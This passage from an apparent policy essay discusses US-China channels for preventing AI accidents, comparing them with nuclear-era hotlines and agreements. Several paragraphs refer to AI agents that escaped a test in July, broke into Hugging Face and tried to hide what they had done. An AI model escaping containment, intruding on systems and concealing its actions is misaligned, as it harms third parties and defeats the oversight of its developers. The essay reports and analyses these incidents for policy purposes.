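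The US government also could not easily check what a company told it. Lee and Hedlin estimate that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. China's government has far more power over its companies, but it divides the work among several ministries and has no comparable specialist centre.

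Information also has to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but nobody told the Russian radar crews. They mistook the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they saw that it was heading out to sea. The other side must be willing to talk, too. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

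The new channel has no means of verification or enforcement, which is why War on the Rocks classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are easy to abandon, and in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under one of them. They can also be expanded. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before they have to use the channel.

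Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons generally. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement, so expectations for another such treaty are low. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

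The law scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin in November that the dialogue should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. That would at least focus the effort on the period before an escape, when threats and rules can still work. But the July agents escaped from a test, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

### Were these only testing failures?

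A sceptic could say that this reads too much into some badly run experiments. OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test without properly isolating the test environment, and Anthropic set up its tests incorrectly. The models did roughly what they were being tested for, but against the wrong targets, and the companies regained control. Nothing in the public record shows an AI surviving for long on its own, gathering resources and resisting every attempt to shut it down, which is what Beall had in mind.

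This is a fair description of the evidence, and these incidents don't prove that superintelligence will escape. But accident measures are needed even if loss of control is brief, because a government could start a war over an intrusion that lasted an afternoon if it thought a rival had ordered it. The more worrying facts from July are that the agents tried to hide what they had done and that their owner took so long to notice. A developer should also have the most control over its agents during a test, since it chooses the tasks and designs the containment.

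*Today's AI Threat*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Stanford's nuclear research centre republished in part, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear war. It instead likens AI to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any target. On this view, AI's damage would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict rather than arrive all at once, and disinformation and fake media are already eroding trust.

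Nuclear winter would starve the country that fired first along with everyone else. Similarly, an AI that escaped from an American laboratory could damage American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones, so each government has a selfish reason to prevent accidents on both sides. The comparison fits less well when an agent breaks into a particular company in three days, because the break-in is sudden, has a specific victim, and could look like an attack.

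Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government, expect governments to act only after an "AI Chernobyl". They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they could imagine a blackout that kills two million people and leads Trump to negotiate directly with Xi. They say a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to approve it, and that nobody can yet verify that China has stopped.

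They may be right about a pause, but the nuclear accident measures required much less, and neither the 1963 hotline nor the 1971 agreement went to the Senate for approval. The 1971 agreement followed two more crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The crashes killed eight airmen and scattered plutonium over farmland and sea ice, but none of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion.
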